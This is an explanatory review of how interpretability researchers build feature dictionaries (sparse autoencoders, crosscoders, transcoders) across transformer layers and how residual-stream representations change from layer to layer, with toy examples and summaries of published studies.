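# Shared or Separate Feature Dictionaries Across the Layers of a Neural Network

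## What can be shared between layers

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does by examining its internal computations. A language model computes with long lists of numbers, called activations, and a single number in a list rarely means anything by itself. Researchers therefore train a second, simpler network to rewrite each list as the sum of a few recurring patterns. The full set of patterns is a *dictionary*, and each pattern is a *latent*. Ideally, each latent corresponds to a *feature*, something the model itself represents, such as "this is a US city", but it may not, so researchers use separate terms.

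Language models often have several dozen layers, and each layer produces its own activations. Researchers can build one dictionary for the whole model, a separate one for each layer, or a design in between. This choice affects how many latents there are to study. It also determines, often before anyone has looked at the data, what counts as the same feature appearing in two layers.

### The layer and the residual stream

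Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, a list of numbers whose length stays the same throughout the model. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes what each layer does. Attention first brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each token separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. The numbers between the two multiplications are the MLP's neurons.

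Neither step overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it:

vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

Researchers call this running vector the *residual stream*. At any depth, it equals the token's starting vector plus everything that attention and the MLPs have added so far. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the full sum.

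Most of the problems with per-layer dictionaries come from this addition. Whatever layer 3 writes is still in the sum at layer 20, unless a layer in between cancels it by writing the opposite. The dictionaries for layer 3, layer 20 and every layer in between can therefore each use a latent to represent the same feature. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give this repetition as the reason for using dictionaries that span several layers.

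### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

Reading the neurons directly mostly fails, though it would be simpler than training a dictionary. *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. For example, a model can store two features that rarely occur together in a single number, using positive values for the first and negative values for the second. A readout that ignores negative values recovers the first feature, and one that ignores positive values recovers the second. Both fail only when the features occur together. Shi and colleagues explain that as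 the features become rarer, the share of the variance that this nonlinear readout misses shrinks toward zero, while any linear readout still misses at least half. Real models have thousands of dimensions. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features.

Superposition is still a hypothesis for large models. Barez and colleagues point out that neurons can have mixed meanings even when the layer has room for every feature, and that dictionary methods can find interpretable latents even where there is no superposition.

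The standard tool for the job is the *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe the version that they trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models. It has two parts. The encoder takes an activation vector x and computes one number for each latent i, the latent's activation:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the latent's encoder direction, bᵢ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A latent stays off unless x points far enough along eᵢ. The decoder then tries to rebuild x from the latents that are on, each of which contributes its own decoder direction dᵢ:

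x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where c is another learned offset. Training adjusts all these weights to make the following loss small, on average over many tokens:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + f₃‖d₃‖ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on activation, weighted by λ. Without the penalty, the SAE could activate any number of latents, and the result would be no easier to interpret than the neurons. The penalty includes the lengths ‖dᵢ‖ because training could otherwise lower the loss with no gain in sparsity, by shrinking every fᵢ and stretching every dᵢ to compensate.

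The usual measure of sparsity is *L0*, the average number of latents active on a token. Gradient descent cannot minimize L0 directly because a count has no useful gradient, so training penalizes the size of the latents' activations instead. Some SAEs keep only the k largest activations on each input, which fixes L0 at k. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. In all three, L0 was below 300 and the dictionary explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the model's activations, leaving up to 35 percent unexplained.

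### Thirteen latents or three

All of this concerns one layer. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a preliminary research note from Anthropic, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) use a hypothetical case to show what happens when a researcher repeats the process at every layer.

Suppose the residual stream at layer L contains feature 1, "this word is *bank*", and feature 2, "this text is about rivers", and both persist in later layers. The MLPs of layers L+2 and L+3 combine them, by something like a logical AND, into feature 3, "a river bank". At layer L+4, the residual stream contains all three features.

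Separate SAEs at the five layers need thirteen latents to represent three features. Features 1 and 2 take up five each, one per layer, and feature 3, present from L+2 onward, takes up three. In a graph with an arrow wherever a latent at one layer influences a latent at the next, ten arrows connect a latent to its own copy one layer on and show only that the feature is still present. The other four represent the computation, with two leading into feature 3 at layer L+2 and two at L+3. An ideal shared dictionary would have three latents and two arrows, one from feature 1 to feature 3 and one from feature 2 to feature 3.

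Something similar happens in trained models. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Lerner, Balcells and colleagues studied the statistical relationships between SAE latents in adjacent layers. Many latents passed through from the previous layer, and some were close to boolean combinations of earlier ones. Others grew more specialized with depth, which the toy example doesn't cover. It is unclear whether a narrower version of an earlier feature should count as the same feature or a new one.

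The shorter diagram, with its three latents and two arrows, also doesn't show that feature 1 has to survive every layer on the way from layer L to layer L+4. Any of those layers could have weakened or erased it. Lindsey and colleagues warn that the causal description they get from a shared dictionary probably differs from that of the underlying model.

### Direction, activation or label

"Sharing a dictionary across layers" can mean three different things.

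A design can share the *direction*, so that one vector represents the latent at every layer. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) do this with a multi-layer SAE. They train a single SAE on the residual stream of every layer and treat each layer's vector as a separate training example. The weights are the same at every layer, but the encoder runs separately at each one, so a latent can be active at layer 3 and inactive at layer 4 for the same token.

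A crosscoder instead shares the *activation*. Each latent has a single activation per token, which applies to all the layers, but its direction can differ from layer to layer.

Layers can also share only a label, added after training. A researcher trains an ordinary SAE at each layer, compares the results, and might conclude that latent 812 at layer 6 and latent 4,077 at layer 7 are the same feature.

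Transcoders fit this list less neatly because they predict an MLP's output instead of reconstructing what is already in the residual stream. Each per-layer transcoder (PLT) predicts the output of one MLP. A latent in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.

| Design | Reads | Rebuilds or predicts | Direction | Activation on a token | Link between layers |
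|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer SAE | Residual stream, one layer at a time | The same vector | One for all layers | Separate at each layer | Built in |
| Crosscoder | Residual stream at several layers together | All of those vectors | One per layer | One for all layers | Built in |
| Matched per-layer SAEs | Residual stream at their own layer | The same vector | One per layer | Separate at each layer | Label added after training |
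| PLTs | MLP input at their own layer | That MLP's output | One per layer | Separate at each layer | None |
| CLT | Residual stream at one layer | MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones | One for each layer it writes to | One, computed where it reads | Built in |

Each design assumes that whatever it shares stays the same across layers. If the model rotates a feature between layers 5 and 15, a multi-layer SAE needs a second latent for it, and the two latents will look like two features. A crosscoder can handle the rotation with one latent, but each latent's decoder directions have fixed lengths, so the ratio between its strength at layer 5 and its strength at layer 15 is the same on every token. One such latent therefore can't capture a feature that persists to layer 15 in some sentences but disappears by layer 10 in others.

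Labels added after training impose nothing on the training, but they are affected by its randomness. Barez and colleagues report that SAEs trained on the same data with different random seeds often share fewer than half their latents, with the frequent and semantically clear ones the most stable. Because this happens even within a single layer, part of any disagreement between the dictionaries for layers 6 and 7 may have nothing to do with the model. Lindsey and colleagues give this randomness as a main reason to link the layers during training, though they grant that clustering latents afterwards might in theory work as well.

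### When two latents count as the same feature

Researchers use three tests to tell whether a latent at one layer and a latent at another stand for the same feature, a question that underlies the choice of design.

Features in two layers can have the *same direction*. The usual measure is the cosine similarity between their decoder directions, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

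*Active on the same tokens.* Run both latents over a large body of text and count how often they are on together.

To test whether two latents have the same *causal role*, we can intervene on each and compare the effects. Barez and colleagues list the questions to ask of a single latent: whether switching it off removes the concept from the model's behavior, whether switching it on alone produces the concept, and whether the effect matches the concept and nothing else. If two latents have the same causal role, the answers should be the same for both.

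Lindsey and colleagues distinguish the first two tests when they compare crosscoders with an older method by Yun and colleagues (2021), which fits one dictionary to all layers. The older method treats a feature as the same across layers if its direction is the same, while a crosscoder treats it as the same if it is active on the same data. Some work uses one test to match features and another to grade the matches. *Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024), for example, pairs latents at different layers by the squared difference between their weights, then measures how often the paired latents are active together. This is a sensible check because latents with similar weights are not necessarily active together.

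An invented case shows how much the answers can differ. Latent A, at layer 4, is active on the names of US cities and writes along a direction u. Setting A to zero makes the model fail to complete "Chicago is in the state of". At layer 9, an MLP reads u, cancels it, and writes the same information along v, at right angles to u. A later layer reuses u for the names of sports teams.

A researcher who trains an SAE at layer 15 will find latent B, which writes along u and is active on sports teams, and latent C, which writes along v and is active on US cities. A matches B by direction and C by tokens. For the third test, causal role, the researcher sets C to zero. The model still names the right state, because attention at layer 7 had already carried the city's identity to the end of the sentence, but it puts a comma after the city's name less reliably, so A matches neither latent by causal role.

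The step at layer 9 is plausible. Lindsey and colleagues found signs that MLPs often pass a feature on and change only its direction. They call this change in direction across layers *feature drift*.

The causal test is too strict if it requires that removing either of two latents from different layers has the same effect. If a feature keeps the same direction and strength from layer 4 to layer 15, removing it at layer 4 takes it away from every layer above, while removing it at layer 15 affects only the layers after that. The two interventions will have different effects even though the feature hasn't changed. A usable causal test has to be narrower, for instance whether one particular later component responds to both latents in the same way.

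The first two tests can disagree even within a single layer. Researchers sometimes build synthetic activations from features they chose themselves, so that they know the right answer. In one such study, which Shi and colleagues review, a dictionary's directions were closest to the truth at one L0 and its activations at another. Whoever sets a dictionary's sparsity therefore also favors one test or the other in the later comparison, probably without meaning to.

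### Persistence and cross-layer superposition

In the thirteen-latent example, features 1 and 2 are present from layer L onward, but the MLPs in layers L+2 and L+3 both help compute feature 3. *Cross-layer superposition* is when several layers jointly compute one feature in this way, as if they were parts of a single wide layer.

Two consecutive MLPs both read from the residual stream and add to it. Lindsey and colleagues describe them as almost parallel branches, with one extra connection that lets the earlier MLP influence the later one. If a computation takes only one step and the model has dozens of layers, there is little reason for training to put all the neurons for that step in layer 17 when some of them would work just as well in layer 18.

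A wide MLP can compute the AND of every pair of features in some set using far fewer neurons than there are pairs. Suppose its neurons are distributed at random among the MLPs of a deep network, which keeps inputs and outputs in separate parts of the residual stream so that no layer's output can disturb another layer's input. The deep network then computes exactly what the wide MLP did, but no single layer computes any of the ANDs. A dictionary trained halfway through the network is trained on sums with half their terms missing, which need not resemble weaker versions of the final outputs.

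Persistence and cross-layer superposition both put a feature in the stream at many layers, but the feature's strength should develop differently. A feature that one layer writes and the rest leave alone might have strengths of 0, 1, 1, 1 over four successive layers, while a feature that three layers build together might have strengths of 0, 0.4, 0.7, 1. Amplification, in which one layer produces the feature on its own and later layers strengthen it, can give the same rising curve. Lindsey and colleagues raise this as a rival explanation for the gradual growth they observed. Deleting the feature just after it first appears could distinguish amplification from cross-layer superposition. A layer that was amplifying the feature would have nothing to amplify, whereas a layer that was computing its own share from the original inputs would still write that share.

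The distinction matters for the choice of dictionary because the two problems need different remedies. Persistence produces copies, and labeling them as copies is enough to deal with them. With cross-layer superposition, the separate dictionaries may hold no complete version of the feature to label. This problem is worst for PLTs, because each is trained on only one MLP's contribution. It is less severe for an SAE on the residual stream, which sums the contributions of all the layers below, and Templeton and colleagues chose the residual stream partly for this reason. But this doesn't help with a feature that the layers above have yet to complete.

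It remains uncertain how much cross-layer superposition real models contain. Shi and colleagues found no published theoretical limit on how many features a group of layers can hold jointly, although such limits exist for a single layer. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026) casts doubt on whether dictionary learning can resolve superposition among MLP neurons even within one layer. The paper is "cautiously optimistic" about untangling the cross-layer kind with graphs that group related neurons.

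## How much representations change from one layer to the next

A shared dictionary only makes sense if the layers have something in common. Before training a dictionary, researchers can check this by comparing a token's residual stream at different layers.

### The vector gets longer

Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual Stream Norms Grow Exponentially over the Forward Pass*, measured the norm, or length, of the residual stream vector. In GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from 2019, the norm grew by about 4.5 percent per layer between layers 5 and 41, or roughly fivefold. Most of the other models they tried also had long stretches of exponential growth, but in a few the norm fell at some depths.

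Heimersheim and Turner favor an explanation based on normalization, which the addition formula leaves out. Before the residual stream enters attention or the MLP, a normalization step rescales it to a standard length. This removes information about how large an old feature is in the raw stream, which makes the feature hard to cancel. It is easier to write new features slightly larger than the old ones, which then shrink as a share of the total. In GPT-2 XL, the attention weights grow with depth at about the same rate as attention's output, so part of the growth is built into the weights. Heimersheim and Turner present their explanation of why this happens as a guess.

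The norm of the residual stream also grows in newer models. Over the layers that *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) analyzed, it rose by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) found that in Llama 3.1 70B, the stream grows faster than the layers' outputs do. Most layers in the second half therefore change the stream proportionally less than those in the first.

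Some recent architectures change how layers' outputs are combined. *LayerRoPE* (2026) describes two approaches: Attention Residuals replace the plain sum with a learned combination of earlier layers' outputs, and Hyper-Connections widen the single stream into several parallel ones. Dictionary designs that assume a single running sum would need to be adapted for these models.

Growth in vector length is a minor problem for a shared dictionary if it is corrected. If vectors at a late layer are five times as long as those at an early one, the same proportional error adds 25 times as much to the squared loss, so training will put too little weight on the early layers. Dividing each layer's vectors by their typical length removes the imbalance.

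### Why neighboring layers look alike

Lawson and colleagues compared the directions of each token's vectors at adjacent layers by measuring their cosine similarity, averaged over 10 million tokens. They used Pythia, a family of research models released in 2023 in many sizes, and found that adjacent layers were more similar in larger models.

Lawson and colleagues subtracted each layer's mean vector before comparing layers. This matters because every token's vector can contain the same large offset, which carries no information about the token. For example, if the offset has length 3 and is the same at both layers, while the token-dependent part has length 1, stays perpendicular to the offset, and turns by 90 degrees between layers, the cosine similarity of the whole vectors is 0.9. After subtraction, it is 0. They describe the subtraction as a control for norm growth, but cosine similarity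 already ignores length, so the shared offset is the better reason for it.

Subtracting the mean doesn't help with coordinates that vary enormously from token to token. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found two such coordinates in Pythia 12B, both appearing at layer 4, that dominated their comparison of layers. Once they removed the two, the similarity between layers' patterns of variation fell smoothly as the number of layers between them increased.

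High similarity between neighbors also follows from the arithmetic of adding. Imagine a model in which every layer writes a vector of length 1, at right angles to everything written before. No layer repeats or refines anything. After ℓ layers, the stream has length √ℓ, and its cosine similarity with the stream one layer later is

√(ℓ / (ℓ + 1))

If the residual stream were a sum of equal-sized, mutually orthogonal updates, one per layer, the cosine similarity between the stream after layer n and after layer n + 1 would be √(n/(n + 1)). This is 0.87 at layer 3 and 0.96 at layer 12, the midpoints of the smallest Pythia model (6 layers) and the 1.4-billion-parameter one (24 layers). Some of the rise in similarity with model size may therefore reflect only the number of layers.

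Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, tested how well this arithmetic holds in sixteen models, including Qwen3.5, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1. They condensed the similarities between all pairs of layers into one number, which equals the number of layers if the layers are all unrelated and 1 if they are all identical. For the imaginary model above, with L layers, this number is 2L/(L + 1), which is always below 2. For the real models with at least 7 billion parameters, which have 32 to 64 layers, it was between 1.15 and 2.30.

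Untrained models with random weights scored about the same. For the 64-layer Qwen3.5-27B, the score divided by the number of layers was 0.021 after training and 0.022 before. Training does have an effect, since fifteen of the sixteen models scored 20 to 44 percent below the imaginary model, mostly because their layers' contributions resemble one another. But a high similarity score alone is weak evidence that a model has learned to preserve anything.

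Cosine similarity is even weaker evidence about individual features. Suppose that 100 features of equal strength are active on a token, all at right angles to each other, and that one of them moves to a completely new direction at the next layer. The cosine similarity of the two vectors is 0.99. A multi-layer SAE would need an extra latent for the new direction, but the score does not show this. The measure that Gahtan and colleagues use is even less informative here because it ignores rotation. If one layer's vectors were an exact rotation of another's, with every feature in a new direction, the two layers would count as identical.

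Low similarity between two layers also doesn't show that the old features changed, because adding many new features lowers the similarity even if every old feature stays the same.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

A more demanding test is whether one fixed procedure can read the residual stream at every layer. To read the last layer, the model normalizes the final vector and multiplies it by the *unembedding matrix*, which holds one direction for each token in the vocabulary. The model then converts the resulting scores, called logits, into probabilities for the next token.

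The *logit lens*, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies this final step early:

logit lens(h) = Norm(h) · W

Here h is the residual stream after some intermediate layer and W is the unembedding matrix. The final vector is h plus what the remaining layers add, so the logit lens in effect sets those additions to zero. The result is informative only if the intermediate layer already holds its information along the directions that W uses.

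The logit lens works fairly well in GPT-2, where the predictions approach the final one layer by layer. Belrose and colleagues found that it fails in some other models. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top prediction at more than half the layers was often just the input token. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens was also biased toward some tokens compared with the model's final output. Averaged over many texts, the two distributions differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of a small Pythia model and one about 75 times its size differ by 0.0068 bits.

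Their *tuned lens* adds a correction for each layer:

tuned lens(h) = Norm(A h + b) · W

The vector b represents the average of what the remaining layers add. The matrix A can stretch, rotate or mix directions, so it can translate from the layer's coordinates to those of the final layer. Together, A and b make an *affine map*. Belrose and colleagues trained one such map per layer to make the lens's output match the model's final prediction, without changing the model. They initialized A as the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged.

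In models of up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens consistently predicted the next token better than the logit lens. A map trained for one layer usually worked on nearby layers with a modest loss in performance, and the loss was larger where the layers' patterns of variation differed more. If every layer used the same coordinates, the learned maps would have had little to correct. These results suggest that the basis changes gradually through the model rather than staying fixed, so a dictionary might serve a few neighboring layers better than all of them.

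It is harder to say how much of the tuned lens's advantage comes from changing coordinates. The offset b accounts for some of it. The matrix A can also imitate some of the later layers' computation. If a middle layer represents "the capital of France" and a later MLP turns this into "Paris", A can learn to map the first direction straight to the second, although these are different features. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) found that in a 12-layer model about three quarters of what a layer adds is a fixed linear function of its input, so A could imitate much of what the later layers add.

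The logit lens may also fail to find an answer because the model hasn't computed it yet. In Oskin's *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026), also on 12-layer models, the final prediction became the top candidate and stayed there from layer 9.2 on average. A rotation of the earlier vector explained only 38 percent of the change between layers 8 and 11. Most of the later vector was new content, so the model had mostly computed its answer late rather than rotated an existing one into a form the lens could read.

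### Four kinds of change

These measurements mix together several changes that matter differently for a dictionary. If the residual stream is a sum of features, each with a strength and a direction, there are four ways for it to differ between two layers:

- **Rescaling** multiplies every direction by the same number.
- **A common rotation** turns every direction in the same way, so that the angles between features stay the same.
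- **Drift specific to one feature** changes that feature's direction relative to the others.
- **Turnover** changes which features are present, as layers compute new ones and erase old ones.

The designs differ in which of these they can absorb.

| Design | Rescaling | Common rotation | Drift specific to one feature | Turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer SAE | Yes, after normalizing each layer | No, unless someone undoes the rotation first | No, it needs a second latent | Yes |
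| Crosscoder | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if it happens at the same layers on every token |
| Matched per-layer SAEs | Yes | Yes, if matched by activation | Yes, if matched by activation | Yes, some latents have no match |
| PLTs | Yes | Yes, but with no link between layers | Yes, but with no link between layers | Yes |
| CLT | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly: a latent's later writes are fixed in advance, but other latents can cancel them |

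A rotation of the activations can stop a shared dictionary from working. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) took copies of Pythia-70m trained with different random seeds and applied an SAE trained on one copy to the activations of another. Its reconstructions were worse than guessing the average vector. McCann then used one batch of activations to fit a single rotation between the two copies, and the SAE worked almost as well as on the copy it was trained on. Undoing a rotation between layers should help a multi-layer SAE in the same way. Lawson and colleagues tried something similar by first passing activations through the tuned lens, but their findings hardly changed.

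Some evidence suggests that layers are related by a common rotation. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin estimated one rotation for each step between layers from ordinary text, without concept labels, and checked how well it predicted the movement of a set of concept directions. The rotation explained 93 percent of their arrangement at the next layer, compared with 76 percent if the directions were assumed not to move. It was about 29 degrees per layer, which has a small effect between neighboring layers but could have a large one over ten. The models had 125 million parameters, and it is unclear whether much larger ones behave the same way.

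### Stages of processing

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers from GPT-2 and Pythia models or swapped two adjacent layers. The altered models kept 72 to 95 percent of their original prediction accuracy, except when the change involved the first layer or, in some models, the last. Swapping middle layers did less damage than deleting them. A middle layer that still works when it runs one step early must be able to use its neighbor's input, so the coordinates of the representation can't change much from one middle layer to the next.

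From these and other measurements, Lad and colleagues proposed four stages:

1. *Detokenization* joins tokens into words and names. Early attention looks mostly at the few preceding tokens.
2. *Feature engineering* builds up more abstract features, with little progress toward a prediction.
3. *Prediction ensembling* starts around the middle of the model, where neurons that promote particular next tokens become common.
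4. *Residual sharpening* takes place in the last layers, where neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them.

They warn that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy and that the stages describe averages over many tokens. If the scheme is roughly right, a dictionary for the whole model has to cover word fragments in the early layers and next-token predictions in the late layers, and the features that layers can usefully share are mostly in the middle layers.

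Csordás and colleagues found a similar break halfway through Llama 3.1 70B, a larger and newer model. They measured the cosine similarity between each layer's contribution and the residual stream it adds to. A negative value suggests that the layer is erasing what is already in the stream, and a positive value suggests that it is reinforcing it. After the earliest layers, most layers in the first half tended to have negative values, and the values became positive around the middle. The main results come from only ten math problems, and the measure misses new features written at right angles to the old ones.

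A layer can also erase part of what the previous layer has just written. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) compares the contributions of adjacent layers in a Llama model and looks for cosine similarities below −0.1. That cutoff is about three standard deviations below the average for contributions taken from different tokens, and most of the similarities below it are between −0.15 and −0.25. If the two contributions are equally long, a similarity of −0.2 means that the second layer removes a fifth of what the first wrote. A per-layer dictionary trained between the two layers would treat the whole first contribution as part of the representation, including the fifth that is about to be removed.

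### Concept directions before they settle

Several groups have followed single concepts through the layers. They collect sentences that express a concept and sentences that don't, average each set's activations at every layer, and subtract one average from the other. The difference is the concept's direction at that layer.

Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, measured how the directions representing 17 concepts, such as negation, sentiment and urgency, change across layers in 29 models, including Pythia, GPT-2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. He divided each model's depth into regions around the layers where a concept stood out most clearly. The cosine similarity between a concept's directions at the start and end of a region averaged 0.285. Two estimates of a direction at the same layer, from separate halves of the sentences, agreed at about 0.97. This suggests that noise explains little of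 the change, though it may explain more than the comparison implies, because Henry measured the agreement where the concept was clearest, and the direction at the start of a region is noisier.

Henry describes the directions as settling once a region ends, but the measurements support this only loosely. The average similarity from one layer to the next was about 0.7 within regions and 0.83 between a region's last layer and the layer after it, excluding regions that run to the end of the model. The directions therefore turn more slowly, but Henry did not measure whether they stop turning. Directions taken after settling were also no more effective at removing a concept than directions from other layers at similar depth.

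The direction that represents a concept can depend on the prompt as well as the layer. Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, computed the direction separating true from false statements in Llama 3.1 8B, first with instructions to answer honestly and then with instructions to lie. The two directions were nearly parallel in the earlier layers where the separation first appeared, but the angle between them then grew past 90 degrees until they were almost opposite. The study also included OLMo and Qwen models, and a task about left and right from another person's viewpoint gave a similar pattern.

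This looks like dramatic drift, but turnover alone could produce it. Yang and colleagues kept only the trials where the model followed its instructions, so under the lying prompt every true statement received the answer "False". Suppose the model has one feature for whether the statement is true, with strength t, and computes a second for the answer it is about to give, with strength a, at right angles to the first. The measured direction is the sum of the two under the honest prompt and their difference under the lying prompt. The cosine similarity between these is

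(t² − a²) / (t² + a²)

This equals 1 while a is zero, 0 when the features are equally strong, and −0.8 when the answer is three times as strong as the other feature. The measured directions change greatly although neither feature has moved, and a multi-layer SAE could represent the whole process with one latent for each feature.

Henry's figures are ambiguous in the same way. The difference between the representations of two sets of sentences is the sum of every feature on which the sets differ, so its direction changes whenever the model computes, erases or strengthens one of those features.

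## One dictionary fitted to every layer

The most direct way to share a dictionary is to pool the vectors from all layers and fit one dictionary to them. Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) did this with BERT, a 12-layer language model, in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*. They reasoned that the same directions should appear at many layers because the residual stream is a running sum.

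Their method resembles an SAE but has no encoder. An optimization algorithm searches for the best activations separately for each vector.

One of the latents responds to the word "left". At layer 0, its strongest examples included "left hand" and "left wing" as well as the verb. By layer 4, all of them used "left" as a form of the verb "leave". Yun and colleagues then built a classifier that used only this latent's activation at layer 4 to predict whether "left" was a verb. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 96.5 percent, about the same as the 96.3 percent of a BERT model fine-tuned to label parts of speech.

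The direction stayed the same between layers 0 and 4, but its meaning became narrower. Another latent's meaning changed more. At layer 10, 95.5 percent of the 200 examples that activated it most strongly were unit conversions such as "56 inches (140 cm)". At layers 4 and 6 none were, and parentheses and numbers were enough to activate it, so a label based on layer 10 would be wrong for layer 4.

To see where each latent mattered, Yun and colleagues averaged its 1,000 largest activations at each layer and plotted the averages against depth. The curves were smooth, so the researchers concluded that the model carries a strong early feature through to the last layer, with gradually decreasing weight. The curves don't establish this, because the top 1,000 tokens are chosen separately at each layer. A curve could be smooth even if the latent never stayed active for two consecutive layers on any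 token.

### Training a multi-layer SAE

The multi-layer SAE of Lawson and colleagues lets researchers check what happens on a single token. The smallest Pythia model has 6 layers, each of which produces a vector of 512 numbers per token, so a billion tokens of text give six billion training vectors.

The SAE keeps only the 32 largest activations for each vector, a rule known as TopK. A token therefore has 192 active slots across six layers, and a latent that is active at every layer takes up six of them.

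The loss is the *fraction of variance unexplained* (FVU), the squared error divided by the variance of the input. Dividing by the variance keeps the long vectors of the late layers from dominating training. A smaller loss term trains dead latents, those that no layer has activated in the last 10 million tokens, to predict what the main reconstruction missed.

With 64 latents for each dimension of the residual stream, the SAEs explained about 90 percent of the variance in five Pythia models (FVU between 0.08 and 0.11). Replacing one layer's activations with the reconstruction raised the model's prediction loss by 0.40 to 0.57, which means the model gave the correct next token about 33 to 43 percent less probability (geometric mean). Newer models' activations were harder to reconstruct, with an FVU of 0.21 for Gemma 2 2B and 0.30 for Llama 3.2 3B.

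Lawson and colleagues also trained ordinary SAEs of the same size on single layers of the three smallest Pythia models. Each did best on its own layer. At each layer they compared, the multi-layer SAE did about as well as the SAE trained on that layer, though they did not compare the last layer. For the smallest Pythia model, one dictionary of 32,768 latents can thus replace six with 196,608 latents in total.

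The design uses fewer latents in total than a separate SAE for each layer, but training it on every layer of a given text takes about as much computation as training the separate SAEs on that text. Most of the runs took 12 to 24 hours on a single consumer graphics card.

Lawson and colleagues first tried a different design, which joined each token's vectors from all layers into one long vector. They gave it up for three reasons:

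- One set of activations would describe all the layers at once, so nobody could plot a latent switching on and off with depth.
- The SAE would need the vectors from every layer before it could encode any of them, which makes it harder to compare with single-layer SAEs.
- Attention keeps bringing in information from other tokens. Early vectors mostly describe the token itself and late ones its context, and it wasn't obvious that one set of latents should describe both.

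The first reason matters most here, because the joined design assumes the persistence they wanted to measure. They grant that the joined design might be better suited to cross-layer superposition. Crosscoders use essentially this design.

### When a feature turns between layers

Sharing one direction across layers has a cost if the model rotates its features. Suppose a feature has strength s and points along u at layer 5 and along v at layer 6, with an angle θ between them. A single latent can compromise by pointing halfway, at an angle of θ/2 from each. Its best activation is then s·cos(θ/2) at both layers, and the share of the feature's squared length that it captures is

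cos²(θ/2)

The alternative is to use two latents, one along u and one along v, which together capture everything.

| Turn between the layers | Captured by one latent halfway | Cosine similarity of two separate latents |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 93% | 0.87 |
| 60° | 75% | 0.50 |
| 90° | 50% | 0 |

Under TopK, the two latents together use no more of the 32 slots than a single latent would, because only one of them is active at each layer. The second latent does take up one more place in the dictionary, but there is often room for it among tens of thousands of latents. Training therefore creates an incentive to split a feature whose direction changes across layers, at least if the feature is common.

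The result shows one latent switching off at layer 5 and another switching on at layer 6. A researcher would see the same pattern if the model had erased one feature and computed a new one.

### Many layers overall, few on any one token

Lawson and colleagues expected latents to switch on at some layer and then stay on, as features 1 and 2 do in the thirteen-latent example. To test this, they calculated the share of each latent's total activation on a single token that occurred at each layer, then took the variance of the layer number, weighted by these shares. The variance is zero if the latent is active at only one layer and grows as its activity spreads across layers. They repeated the calculation with activations pooled over 10 million tokens.

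Two hypothetical latents show why both calculations are necessary. Latent P is equally active at layers 2 to 8 on every token. Latent Q is active at only one layer on each token, but over many tokens it is active at each of layers 2 to 8 equally often. The pooled variance is 4 for both, but the variance on a single token is 4 for P and 0 for Q. A curve like those of Yun and colleagues could look the same for both latents.

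The latents in the trained SAEs were much more like Q:

- **Pooled over tokens**, the average latent's variance was 54 to 88 percent of the variance for all latents together. If each latent belonged to a single layer, the figure would be zero.
- **On a single token**, the average variance was only about 1 to 10 percent of the latent's own pooled variance.

The SAE uses the same latents at many layers, but usually not on the same token. The pooled figure tended to be higher in larger models.

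In a deep model, the single-token figure can be low even when latents are active at several layers. Activity spread evenly over 24 layers has a variance of about 48, while a latent active at five consecutive layers has a variance of 2 on that token, or about 4 percent of that. In a 6-layer model, activity at just two adjacent layers would already give about 9 percent, so a low figure suggests that few latents stay active for longer.

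The variance also depends on which layers are involved. Activity at layers 0 and 5 has a higher variance than activity at layers 2, 3 and 4, although it involves fewer layers. Lawson and colleagues also plotted individual prompts, and these plots show many latents active at a single layer.

### Drift, turnover or TopK

A latent may switch off at the next layer for at least three reasons. The feature's direction may have drifted, the model may have stopped representing the feature, or the feature may still be there but too weak to make the top 32.

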